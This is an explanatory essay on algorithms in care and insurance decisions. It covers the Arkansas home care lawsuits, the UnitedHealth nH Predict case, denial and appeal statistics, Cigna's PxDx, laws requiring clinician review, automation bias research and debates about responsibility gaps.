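Arkansas's 2016 switch from nurses' discretion to an algorithm led to lawsuits. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the agency from applying the new method to a group of disabled people who had sued. In 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule behind the method because the agency had not properly told the public that it meant to set hours this way, so people had lost their chance to object before the rule took effect.

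The state was free to try again with proper notice, and it later adopted a new system. The judges did not bar algorithms from setting a person's hours or require that a nurse be able to overrule them.

The lawsuits also revealed unnoticed mistakes. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people and cut hours for most of them. He also described an assessor who had recorded no foot problems for an amputee whose foot was missing. The answer was literally correct, but a nurse who was still setting the hours herself would hardly have given him less help because of it.

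An Australian applicant could make less use of the argument about notice, because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules sets out most of the criteria for each level. But the rules do not include the equations for compounding factors, which the algorithm is supposed to use to account for whatever makes one person's care harder than another's.

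## UnitedHealth's predictions of how long patients need care

Australian law makes the algorithm's result binding, whereas UnitedHealth, the largest private insurer providing Medicare benefits, says its software does not make coverage decisions. Patients and their families have been suing the company in a federal court in Minnesota since 2023. They claim that a program called nH Predict, which forecasts how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, in practice determined when the company stopped paying. No court has yet ruled on this claim.

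### Care after hospital, and who pays for it

Suppose the mother with early dementia breaks her hip and has an operation. She no longer needs a hospital bed but cannot yet walk to the bathroom, so her doctor wants her to go to a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists look after people for a few weeks. Post-acute care also includes inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which offer more intensive therapy, for example after a stroke, and long-term care hospitals, which treat people with several serious conditions. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays the bills directly, spent an average of $16,000 on each nursing-facility stay in 2023, $24,000 on each rehabilitation stay and $43,000 on each long-term care hospital stay, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

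More than half of the people in Medicare are now in Medicare Advantage plans, where the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per member to provide Medicare benefits. In 2026, 95% of members were in plans that require prior authorization for a nursing-facility stay. An insurer can also stop paying for a stay that has already begun, and the lawsuit is mainly about this.

### What the families claim and what the company answers

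Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family thought he still needed rehabilitation and paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. His estate is the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit.

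The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarizes the plaintiffs' allegations that nH Predict recommends an amount of post-acute care by comparing a patient with similar patients, and that UnitedHealth used this figure regardless of what the patient's doctor advised. Employees allegedly had to follow it or risk losing their jobs. The plaintiffs also say that when patients won an appeal, the company immediately sent another denial, and that it paid the few claims that neared the end of the appeals process so that none would reach a court.

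The newsletter says that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict, compared patients with about six million others in a database. According to the newsletter, internal documents show that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days.

UnitedHealth told the court that it did not use nH Predict. In the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the company said more narrowly that medical directors make the coverage decisions and the tool helps staff plan care. The two answers are compatible if the company was denying only that it used the tool for coverage decisions. But the medical directors may have had no real authority if they hardly ever departed from the tool's forecast, which the plaintiffs have yet to prove.

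### What the judge decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed two of the seven claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would have a legal case, so his order is not evidence that UnitedHealth did what they allege.

Patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue over Medicare benefits, but none of these patients had done so. Tunheim excused them because some had allegedly got worse or died after going without care, which no later payment could put right, and because the alleged cycle of new denials would have made further appeals pointless.

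UnitedHealth's other objection, that federal Medicare law displaces state law on the same subject, was more successful. Medicare law already regulates how insurers decide what to cover, so Tunheim dismissed five claims, including one that would have required the court to ask whether using nH Predict to deny care was reasonable. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, rest on the company's statement to members in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care.

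So the court can decide whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would make coverage decisions, but not whether an algorithm should make them. This is a narrow basis for holding an insurer to account, because if the documents had mentioned software, these patients might have had no case under state law, however much its use harmed them.

In March 2025 a lawyer for the company asked for permission to seek reconsideration (Pappas, 2025), but the case continued. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The documents concern how the company built nH Predict, whether it intended the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected when it bought naviHealth, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. By autumn 2026 the case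 was moving towards a decision on class certification, which would settle whether the named families may sue on behalf of everyone in their position.

### From a forecast to a cut-off

Suppose the tool finds ten earlier patients like the mother, who stayed for 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 27 and 38 days. The average is 17 days. The insurer tells her daughter that it will stop paying after day 17. Written out, the reasoning is:

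1. Patients like the mother stay for 17 days on average.
2. A patient is owed as many days of care as similar patients have stayed on average.
3. So the mother is owed 17 days.

The forecast supplies only the first premise. The second is an unstated moral premise about what people are owed, so more data about past stays could not establish it.

The premise is also hard to defend. Three of the ten earlier patients stayed longer than 17 days, presumably because they recovered slowly or had complications. If the insurer had applied its cut-off to them, they would have lost 3, 10 and 21 days, or 34 in total. The six who left early would not have stayed any longer, so the average stay would have fallen from 17 days to 13.6. If the company then trained the tool on these shortened stays, it would forecast a stay of under 14 days for the next patient.

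Stopping payment near the predicted date can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Most families cannot afford a nursing facility themselves, so many patients will leave the day the insurer stops paying. A company that kept stays within 1% of the prediction could report an almost perfect record without having learned anything about when patients were ready to leave. The length of past stays is a similarly flawed measure of need, because it also depends on what insurers would pay for and whether anyone at home could help. Relying on it repeats the mistake of the score that used cost to measure need.

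Medicare's rules do not contain the missing premise. They require insurers to consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota points out. UnitedHealth's policy promised to pay "all reasonable and medically necessary expenses". If the mother needs 27 days because her dementia makes it harder to learn to use a walking frame, the average for other patients is not a reason to refuse the last ten days.

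A more accurate tool would help, since one that predicted exactly when a patient recovering from a fall could manage at home would rarely end her coverage too soon. But somebody would first have to decide what managing at home means. It could mean reaching the bathroom with a walker or being as steady as she was before the fall, and it also depends on how much lifting it is fair to expect of her daughter.

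An insurer could defend a weaker premise, that day 17 is a sensible time to check whether a patient still needs to be there. The forecast would then prompt a review of the mother's needs without deciding the result. A public programme could also decide openly to pay for a fixed number of days after a hip fracture, much as Oregon's legislature decided where on its list to stop paying. People could argue about whether the limit was fair, but the programme would not be claiming that it reflected one woman's needs.

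### What the denial figures show

The Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations investigated the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers for *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). They used more than 280,000 pages of documents from the companies, according to RISE's *Medicare Advantage prior authorization investigation*. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, and its denial rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold, according to an account of the findings in the records of the North Dakota Legislature (2025). The staff also found that the company's denial rates rose each year while it was introducing automated processes (Axios, 2024).

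The timing fits what the plaintiffs allege, but it does not show that nH Predict caused the increase. The company could have tightened its criteria or pressured reviewers in the same years. Humana and CVS, the other two insurers, also refused post-acute care far more often than other kinds of care.

An overall denial rate can also mislead, because an insurer that stops requiring approval for routine services will have a higher rate even if it refuses no more requests than before. In 2024 UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of prior authorization requests and Humana refused 5.8%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). But UnitedHealth received only 1.0 request per member and Humana 2.2, so both refused about 13 requests for every 100 members. In 2025 UnitedHealth refused 17% of standard requests, compared with an average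 of 12% for the large Medicare Advantage insurers that KFF examined.

That explanation works less well for post-acute care, because nearly all plans require approval for it. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that in June 2024 UnitedHealth refused 71% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 66% of requests for rehabilitation facilities. The refusal rates for all 19 insurers in the review, including UnitedHealth, were 65% and 54%.

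### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those, at least in part. The reversal rate covers only the refusals that were appealed, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be different.

Out of 1,000 refusals, these figures mean 115 appeals, of which about 93 succeeded and 22 failed. Nobody appealed the other 885. If all of those would have failed on appeal, 93 of the 1,000 refusals were reversible. If all of them would have succeeded, 978 were. In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and insurers overturn a share *o* of the appeals, then:

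lowest possible share = a × o

highest possible share = 1 − a × (1 − o)

The table applies this to KFF's figures for all services and to the federal inspector's figures for requests to enter a facility.

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned, of those appealed | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 10% | 98% |
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
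| Nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Rehabilitation facilities, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

KFF's reversal rate of 67% for 2025 allows no such calculation, because insurers did not have to report how many appeals they received.

As with the Australian reviews, people who appeal may differ from those who don't, so the true share could be anywhere between the two limits.

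Even these limits describe reversals, which are not always corrections of mistakes. Some appeals succeed only because the doctor supplies a missing document, and an insurer may also give in for reasons of its own. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF points out that losing there harms the plan's star rating, the public score that Medicare gives it. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed. This rate could mean that the first reviews were very poor, or that the company had decided such appeals were not worth fighting. In the second case, it would still have saved money on denied patients who did not appeal.

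The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs allege that over 90% of the claim denials that patients appealed were reversed. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs also say in the complaint that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with 9,980 denials never appealed. The share of all denials that would be reversed on appeal could then be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. The allegation about appeals may well be accurate, but it is almost no evidence of how often the tool was wrong.

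### Checking denials that nobody appealed

A better method is to draw a random sample of denials, appealed or not, and have experts read the files. The inspector general of the federal health department did this for a 2022 report on denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials appealed that year, a much higher rate than the estimated error rate.

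The 2019 finding that 13% of denials were wrong is the nearest thing to a human baseline, but a rough one, because some insurers were already using software. It still suggests that human reviewers made mistakes before algorithms arrived. Some insurers had refused care under criteria stricter than Medicare's, and others had asked for documents that were unnecessary or already in the file. If 13% of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 were also wrong, insurers would have made about 530,000 mistakes that year.

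No comparable figure exists for nH Predict. The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined nursing-facility requests. NaviHealth handled half of the requests, for UnitedHealth and other insurers, and refused 14% of those it handled. Insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11%, and other contractors refused 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

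The 97%, which critics cite in support of the lawsuit, covers requests to enter a facility, but the lawsuit is mainly about how long patients could stay. It also covers all of naviHealth's refusals, whether or not a forecast played a part. The inspector general could not tell from the data which denials were wrong. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that the inspector general's office plans to review a sample of case files on post-acute care, which could provide an error rate.

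### The algorithm, the incentive or both

A Medicare Advantage insurer keeps whatever it does not spend from its fixed payment, so each day the mother spends in a facility costs it money. The inspector general's 2022 report, quoted by the American physical therapists' association (APTA 2022), said that this way of paying "can create an incentive" to refuse care that traditional Medicare would have covered. The 2026 report found that for-profit plans refused nursing-facility care more often than nonprofit ones. According to the Medicare Rights Center, the report also noted that plans gain by refusing a nursing-facility stay and approving cheaper care, such as nursing visits at home.

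The incentive has some good effects. An insurer that sends the mother home too early may have to pay for another broken hip, and a facility that charges by the day gains from keeping her too long. AHIP, the insurers' association, told Healthcare Dive that the cost and quality of post-acute care vary widely, and that many denials result from paperwork errors. If some stays are longer than patients need, comparing each patient with similar patients is a reasonable way to find those stays.

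The same forecast would be harmless with a different incentive. A nursing facility could use it to order a walking frame and have a rail fitted in the mother's bathroom by day 17, then keep her longer if she was not ready. An insurer without any forecast could still tell its reviewers to shorten stays by a tenth. In June 2024, denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another, while the rates for naviHealth and insurers' own reviewers differed by only three percentage points. Other insurers also reversed most of the denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing-facility appeals, so for the overall reversal rate to reach 95%, the others must have reversed at least roughly nine in ten of theirs.

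These figures suggest that an insurer's policies matter more than whether it uses this particular contractor. But UnitedHealthcare already received fixed payments in 2019, so that incentive alone cannot easily explain why its denial rate more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. Automation is one plausible additional cause.

If the 1% target existed as the newsletter describes it, it shows how a forecast could give managers more control over reviewers than an instruction to save money. A reviewer who is told only to save money still judges each patient, and can decide that the mother needs another week. With a forecast, the manager can compare the reviewer's decision with a number for every patient. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Even if the target applied only to the average over many patients, a reviewer who gave the mother an extra week would have to cut a total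 of one week from other patients' stays to meet it.

HEALTH CARE un-covered argues that the tool may be working as designed, because its errors overwhelmingly lead to denials of care. Patients appeal only refusals, so appeals cannot show that. The documents the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce could be better evidence, because they may show what managers expected the forecasts to save and what happened to employees who let patients stay longer.

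## Laws that require a person to make the denial

The families in Minnesota can sue partly because UnitedHealth told its members in writing that clinicians would make the decisions about their care. Since 2023, regulators and state legislatures have legally required many insurers to have clinicians make these decisions. Most of the new rules require a licensed clinician to review a refusal before the insurer sends it, but they are much less specific about how careful the review must be.

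### What Medicare Advantage insurers must do

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued the main federal rule in April 2023. An insurer must base a decision about medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. The insurer may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish them with the supporting evidence. The current text of the rule is on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

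If the insurer expects to refuse any part of a request as medically unnecessary, a doctor or other suitable professional with a current licence must review the decision first. This reviewer needs "sufficient medical and other expertise", according to the text on FindLaw. The Code of Federal Regulations also makes each insurer's medical director responsible for the clinical accuracy of these decisions.

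None of these provisions mentions algorithms, but CMS explained how they apply in a February 2024 memo. AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans* quotes the memo as saying that an algorithm does not comply if it bases coverage on a larger data set "instead of the individual patient's medical history". So an insurer cannot end the mother's rehabilitation on day 17 just because similar patients went home then. But it can start from day 17, have a clinician read her notes and arrive at the same date. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* summarises work by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who points out that the rule does not specify how free the reviewer must be to depart from the software's answer. CMS chose not to add AI requirements for 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

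### California, Arizona and other states

State laws apply to many private plans that the Medicare rule does not cover, although federal law keeps states from regulating most plans that employers fund themselves.

California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another competent clinician may decide that question, after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer that refuses care must explain why and give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible. Regulators can inspect the software. California already required a clinician to make these refusals, so the bill's main change was to limit the software.

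Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) took effect after 30 June 2026. Before an insurer refuses a request or a claim as medically unnecessary, its medical director must "individually review the denial", use "independent medical judgment" and not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law never mentions AI, although Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents it as protection from AI. Legislators dropped two provisions from an earlier version, one that banned AI from refusing anything that called for medical judgement and another that made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to refuse a claim without reviewing it individually.

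One advantage of the final wording is that "any other source" includes simple software and a manager's instructions as well as AI. But "solely" is weak, because a director who accepts the software's recommendation after a glance at the file could say he relied on both. In September 2025 Arizona also stopped requiring the medical director to sign written refusals of prior authorization by hand, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, though the insurer's records must still identify the director.

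Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), which passed with no votes against it, lets algorithms approve requests for prior authorization on their own but not refuse them without human review. This is sensible, because a wrong approval usually wastes money while a wrong refusal can leave someone without treatment. Insurers must also report each year the percentage of their refusals made with help from AI, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

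RISE counts seven states that passed laws of this kind in 2026. Utah, like Arizona, requires independent medical judgement. Iowa lets AI do the first review but not serve as the only basis for a refusal. Alabama requires insurers to certify every year that they check their AI for accuracy (Holland & Knight, 2026). A bill pending in Oklahoma is weaker. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions* notes that it would require people to review each refusal but would not stop them from relying on the AI's output.

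### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that the order could weaken enforcement and push states towards rules that insurers can easily evade.

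The order did not repeal any state law, and Congress has been unwilling to do so either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would restrict state rules only for developers of very large models. It would preserve state rules for organisations that use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An insurer that buys its software would normally be one of those organisations, so the state laws on refusals would probably survive. As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding them.

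### Article 22, SCHUFA and the AI Act

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers many kinds of automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give her view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Automated decisions based on health data need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

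A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

A German lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA would not disclose the weights and said the lender had made the decision. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could be left without an explanation from either company, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency could say it had not made the decision.

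A European patient could use the same argument if her insurer bought forecasts from another company and almost always followed them. She would need evidence of how often the insurer's reviewers departed from the forecasts. The American state laws mostly require that a clinician take part, which an insurer can show much more easily.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems most relevant here, including software that public authorities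 use to decide who is eligible for health services. For private health insurers, the Act lists only software that assesses risk and sets prices, so a tool that helps refuse a member's claim may not be covered.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In a joint article in March 2023, Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica described how the insurer Cigna handled some claims for care that patients had already received. Software called PxDx compared the code for each test or procedure with the diagnosis. If the two did not match Cigna's list, the software sent the claim to a company doctor to deny. Doctors could deny claims in batches without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

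Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and that sped up payment for routine services. It also said that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The last point is fair, but a patient whose claim Cigna refused could still receive a bill.

The doctors' approval added very little. If they only had to confirm that two codes did not match, they had no medical decision to make, and Cigna could have let the software send the refusal under the company's name. If a patient's history could have justified the test despite the mismatch, nobody could have found that out in 1.2 seconds.

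California's bill would cover a tool like PxDx because it applies to any software and to reviews after treatment. Arizona's law also covers claims, and refusing them in batches of 50 would be hard to describe as individual review. Washington's rule would not apply because it concerns requests made before treatment. Its detailed duties also rely on a definition of AI as models trained on data, and Cigna says PxDx was not such a model.

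### Requests that no clinician sees

In July 2026 UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter accepts that such statements are technically true. But she points out that software approves the simple requests and sends the others to a clinician, so "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Sutter works for a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who are often in dispute with insurers, but her description of the process does not depend on siding with hospitals and doctors.

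Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. The software approves 850, and clinicians read the other 150 and refuse 100. The insurer can truthfully say that a clinician made every refusal. It then changes a setting so that the software approves only 700. Clinicians now read 300 requests and refuse 150. They approve half of what they read, up from a third, but 50 more patients are refused the care they asked for.

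Sorting may also influence the clinicians, because a reviewer who sees only requests the software would not approve may come to expect something wrong with them. Sutter says she is not accusing doctors of bias. An insurer could check for this effect by mixing in some requests the software had approved, without telling the reviewers which ones.

The new laws mostly let software sort requests, and Washington's does so explicitly. California's is less clear because it says software may not "delay" care, and a request sent to a clinician can wait up to five business days while others are answered immediately. But if that wait counted as a delay, software could hardly sort requests at all, and the bill was probably not meant to go that far, since it regulates such tools in detail.

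There are good reasons to automate approvals. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) summarises an analysis that Michelle Mello and three Stanford colleagues published in Health Affairs in January 2026. They note Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 93% of requests from 2019 to 2023. Automatic approval could spare those patients a wait and leave reviewers more time for difficult cases. AI could also help doctors' staff send complete requests, since insurers often rely on summaries written by people without clinical training. It could make appeals easier by drafting them from the medical record and predicting which refusals an insurer is likely to reverse.

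Mello and her colleagues also worry that human reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to check AI recommendations. A tool trained on an insurer's past decisions will repeat the faults in those decisions. Mello described this to KFF Health News as replicating "a bad human system". In a 2024 survey of 93 large insurers, 84% were using AI for some purpose, but no public data show whether patients are better or worse off as a result.

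### How Medicare's pilot pays its reviewers

Medicare's six-state pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), brings prior authorization to traditional Medicare, which has rarely required it. Each state has one private contractor. A clinician must review every refusal, so WISeR meets the state laws' main requirement.

The contractors also have a financial incentive to refuse care. CMS pays them a share of the money that Medicare saves when their reviews prevent care it considers wasteful. If the share were 10%, a contractor would earn $500 for preventing a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. CMS adjusts the payment for the quality of the contractor's work, which reduces this incentive but may not remove it, and the clinician who signs the refusal works for the contractor.

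The early approval figures are worrying but hard to interpret. The Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, which wants to end the pilot, reports that one contractor in Washington State approved only 47% of the requests it decided through 30 March. It also describes backlogs, and patients in all six states waiting in pain while their doctors sought a decision. CMS chose services for WISeR that it already suspected of overuse, so Medicare Advantage's 93% approval rate is not a fair comparison. Doctors' offices were also new to the process and may have sent incomplete requests. The 15% fall in spinal injections mentioned earlier comes from independent researchers but is just as hard to interpret.

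### What people do with a machine's advice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a bad algorithm by saying that a person will catch its mistakes, then blame that person when they don't. He proposed that agencies be required to show, before using an algorithm, that its use is justified and that their form of oversight works.

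Experiments with doctors support the first part of his argument. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, the researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

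Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. For a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. Those who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, while those who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

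These studies tested diagnosis, where an answer is right or wrong. An insurance reviewer must often decide what is reasonable and rarely learns when she is wrong, so she may be at least as likely as the participants to go along with the software. But her error rate can't be estimated from these experiments, partly because they included far more wrong suggestions than a good tool would make.

People can do better under other conditions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff in a Pennsylvania county who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's software show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the radiologists, who had only the image and the suggestion, they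 could draw on what the caller had told them and search the county's records. The study is good evidence that human oversight can work.

Fear of blame may also affect reviewers. In a 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI, Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to imagine being jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When AI had detected the bleed, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when AI had missed it too. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow the software even when she thinks it is wrong. For an insurance reviewer, the pressure is more likely to come from an employer. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that its staff risked losing their jobs if they departed from the forecast.

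### Four conditions for a real review

This evidence suggests that the mother's reviewer would need time to read the therapists' notes and perhaps telephone the facility. She would also need information that the software did not use, such as how much the daughter can lift. Mello and colleagues point out that tools for predicting when a patient can leave rehabilitation rarely include data about help at home. The reviewer would need the authority to approve more days herself, and protection for her pay and job if she does so more often than the software recommends.

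The main laws deal with information and authority as follows.

| Rule | Information the reviewer must consider | Authority to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | Patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes | A clinician must review a refusal, but the rule does not define her independence |
| California | Doctor's recommendation, patient's history and circumstances | Yes, only a clinician may decide |
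| Arizona | Not specified | Yes, through "independent medical judgment" |
| Washington | Same as California | Yes, only a clinician may refuse |
| GDPR, Article 22 | All relevant data, according to the guidelines | Yes, according to the guidelines |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Enough to understand the system and its output | Yes, the overseer can disregard or reverse the output |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. California and Washington set deadlines for insurers to answer, which protect patients from delay but can also pressure reviewers to hurry. The AI Act's "necessary support" might include time, though nobody has yet tested that in court.

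The rules in the table also do not expressly protect a reviewer who disagrees with the software. A separate federal rule under the Affordable Care Act comes closer by barring most private health plans from hiring, paying, promoting or dismissing a claims reviewer according to how likely she is to support refusals. The rule does not cover Medicare Advantage, and an insurer could obey it and still discipline a reviewer for being slow, which may have much the same effect.

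A regulator could check whether reviewers are really reviewing files. Insurers already have records of how long each reviewer kept a file open and how often she rejected the software's recommendation. A rejection rate near zero would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the software might be very good. To find out, the regulator could have insurers add test files with plainly wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch.

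## Which parts of the decision should stay with accountable people

Suppose a regulator plants test files at an insurer and finds that the human reviewers make just as many mistakes as the software would make alone. The insurer might reasonably ask why it should keep paying them. One answer is that patients need somebody accountable, even if that person decides no better than a machine.

Accountability matters partly because it improves results. A patient can get a mistake corrected only if someone has a duty to respond to her, and an organisation that is penalised for its mistakes has a reason to look for them. A defender of algorithmic decisions could hope to secure both benefits through audits and fines. But accountability also matters regardless of results, because anyone who limits another person's care owes that person a justification, even if the limit is correct.

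### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines can make responsibility impossible to assign. People usually hold a machine's designer or operator responsible for its faults, because that person controls how it behaves. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that a machine that learns can do things that neither of them controls. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

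Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes the main steps of Sparrow's argument. The more independently the weapon acts, the less fair it is to blame the people who designed it or sent it out. Nobody can punish the machine. If an army blamed the officer who sent it out anyway, it would be punishing him for something he could not control. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

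A model that has learned to give fewer hours to women with daughters at home is a better example of this responsibility gap than a home care formula in which people wrote every number, because nobody chose the model's weight. Even then, the gap may not last. An essay on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that there is no gap when people knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes, and that a gap is most plausible when they do not know that it could. Once complaints have shown an agency that its model gives these women too few hours, its managers know that some will lose hours, even if they cannot tell which ones.

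The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that managers remain fully responsible for decisions they delegate. If a hospital's managers divided its budget themselves, they would have to answer for the result, and he sees no reason why using a machine to divide it should change that.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a European Commission report on driverless cars that lists five possible responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to explain the harm, nobody to blame, nobody to pay, nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody who tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility. If the mother falls during an hour that the agency declined to cover, the law can require the agency to explain its award, compensate her and monitor its model. The law cannot make someone who took reasonable care blameworthy, but that is also true when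 a careful doctor's patient dies, and people do not usually conclude that doctors should stop treating patients.

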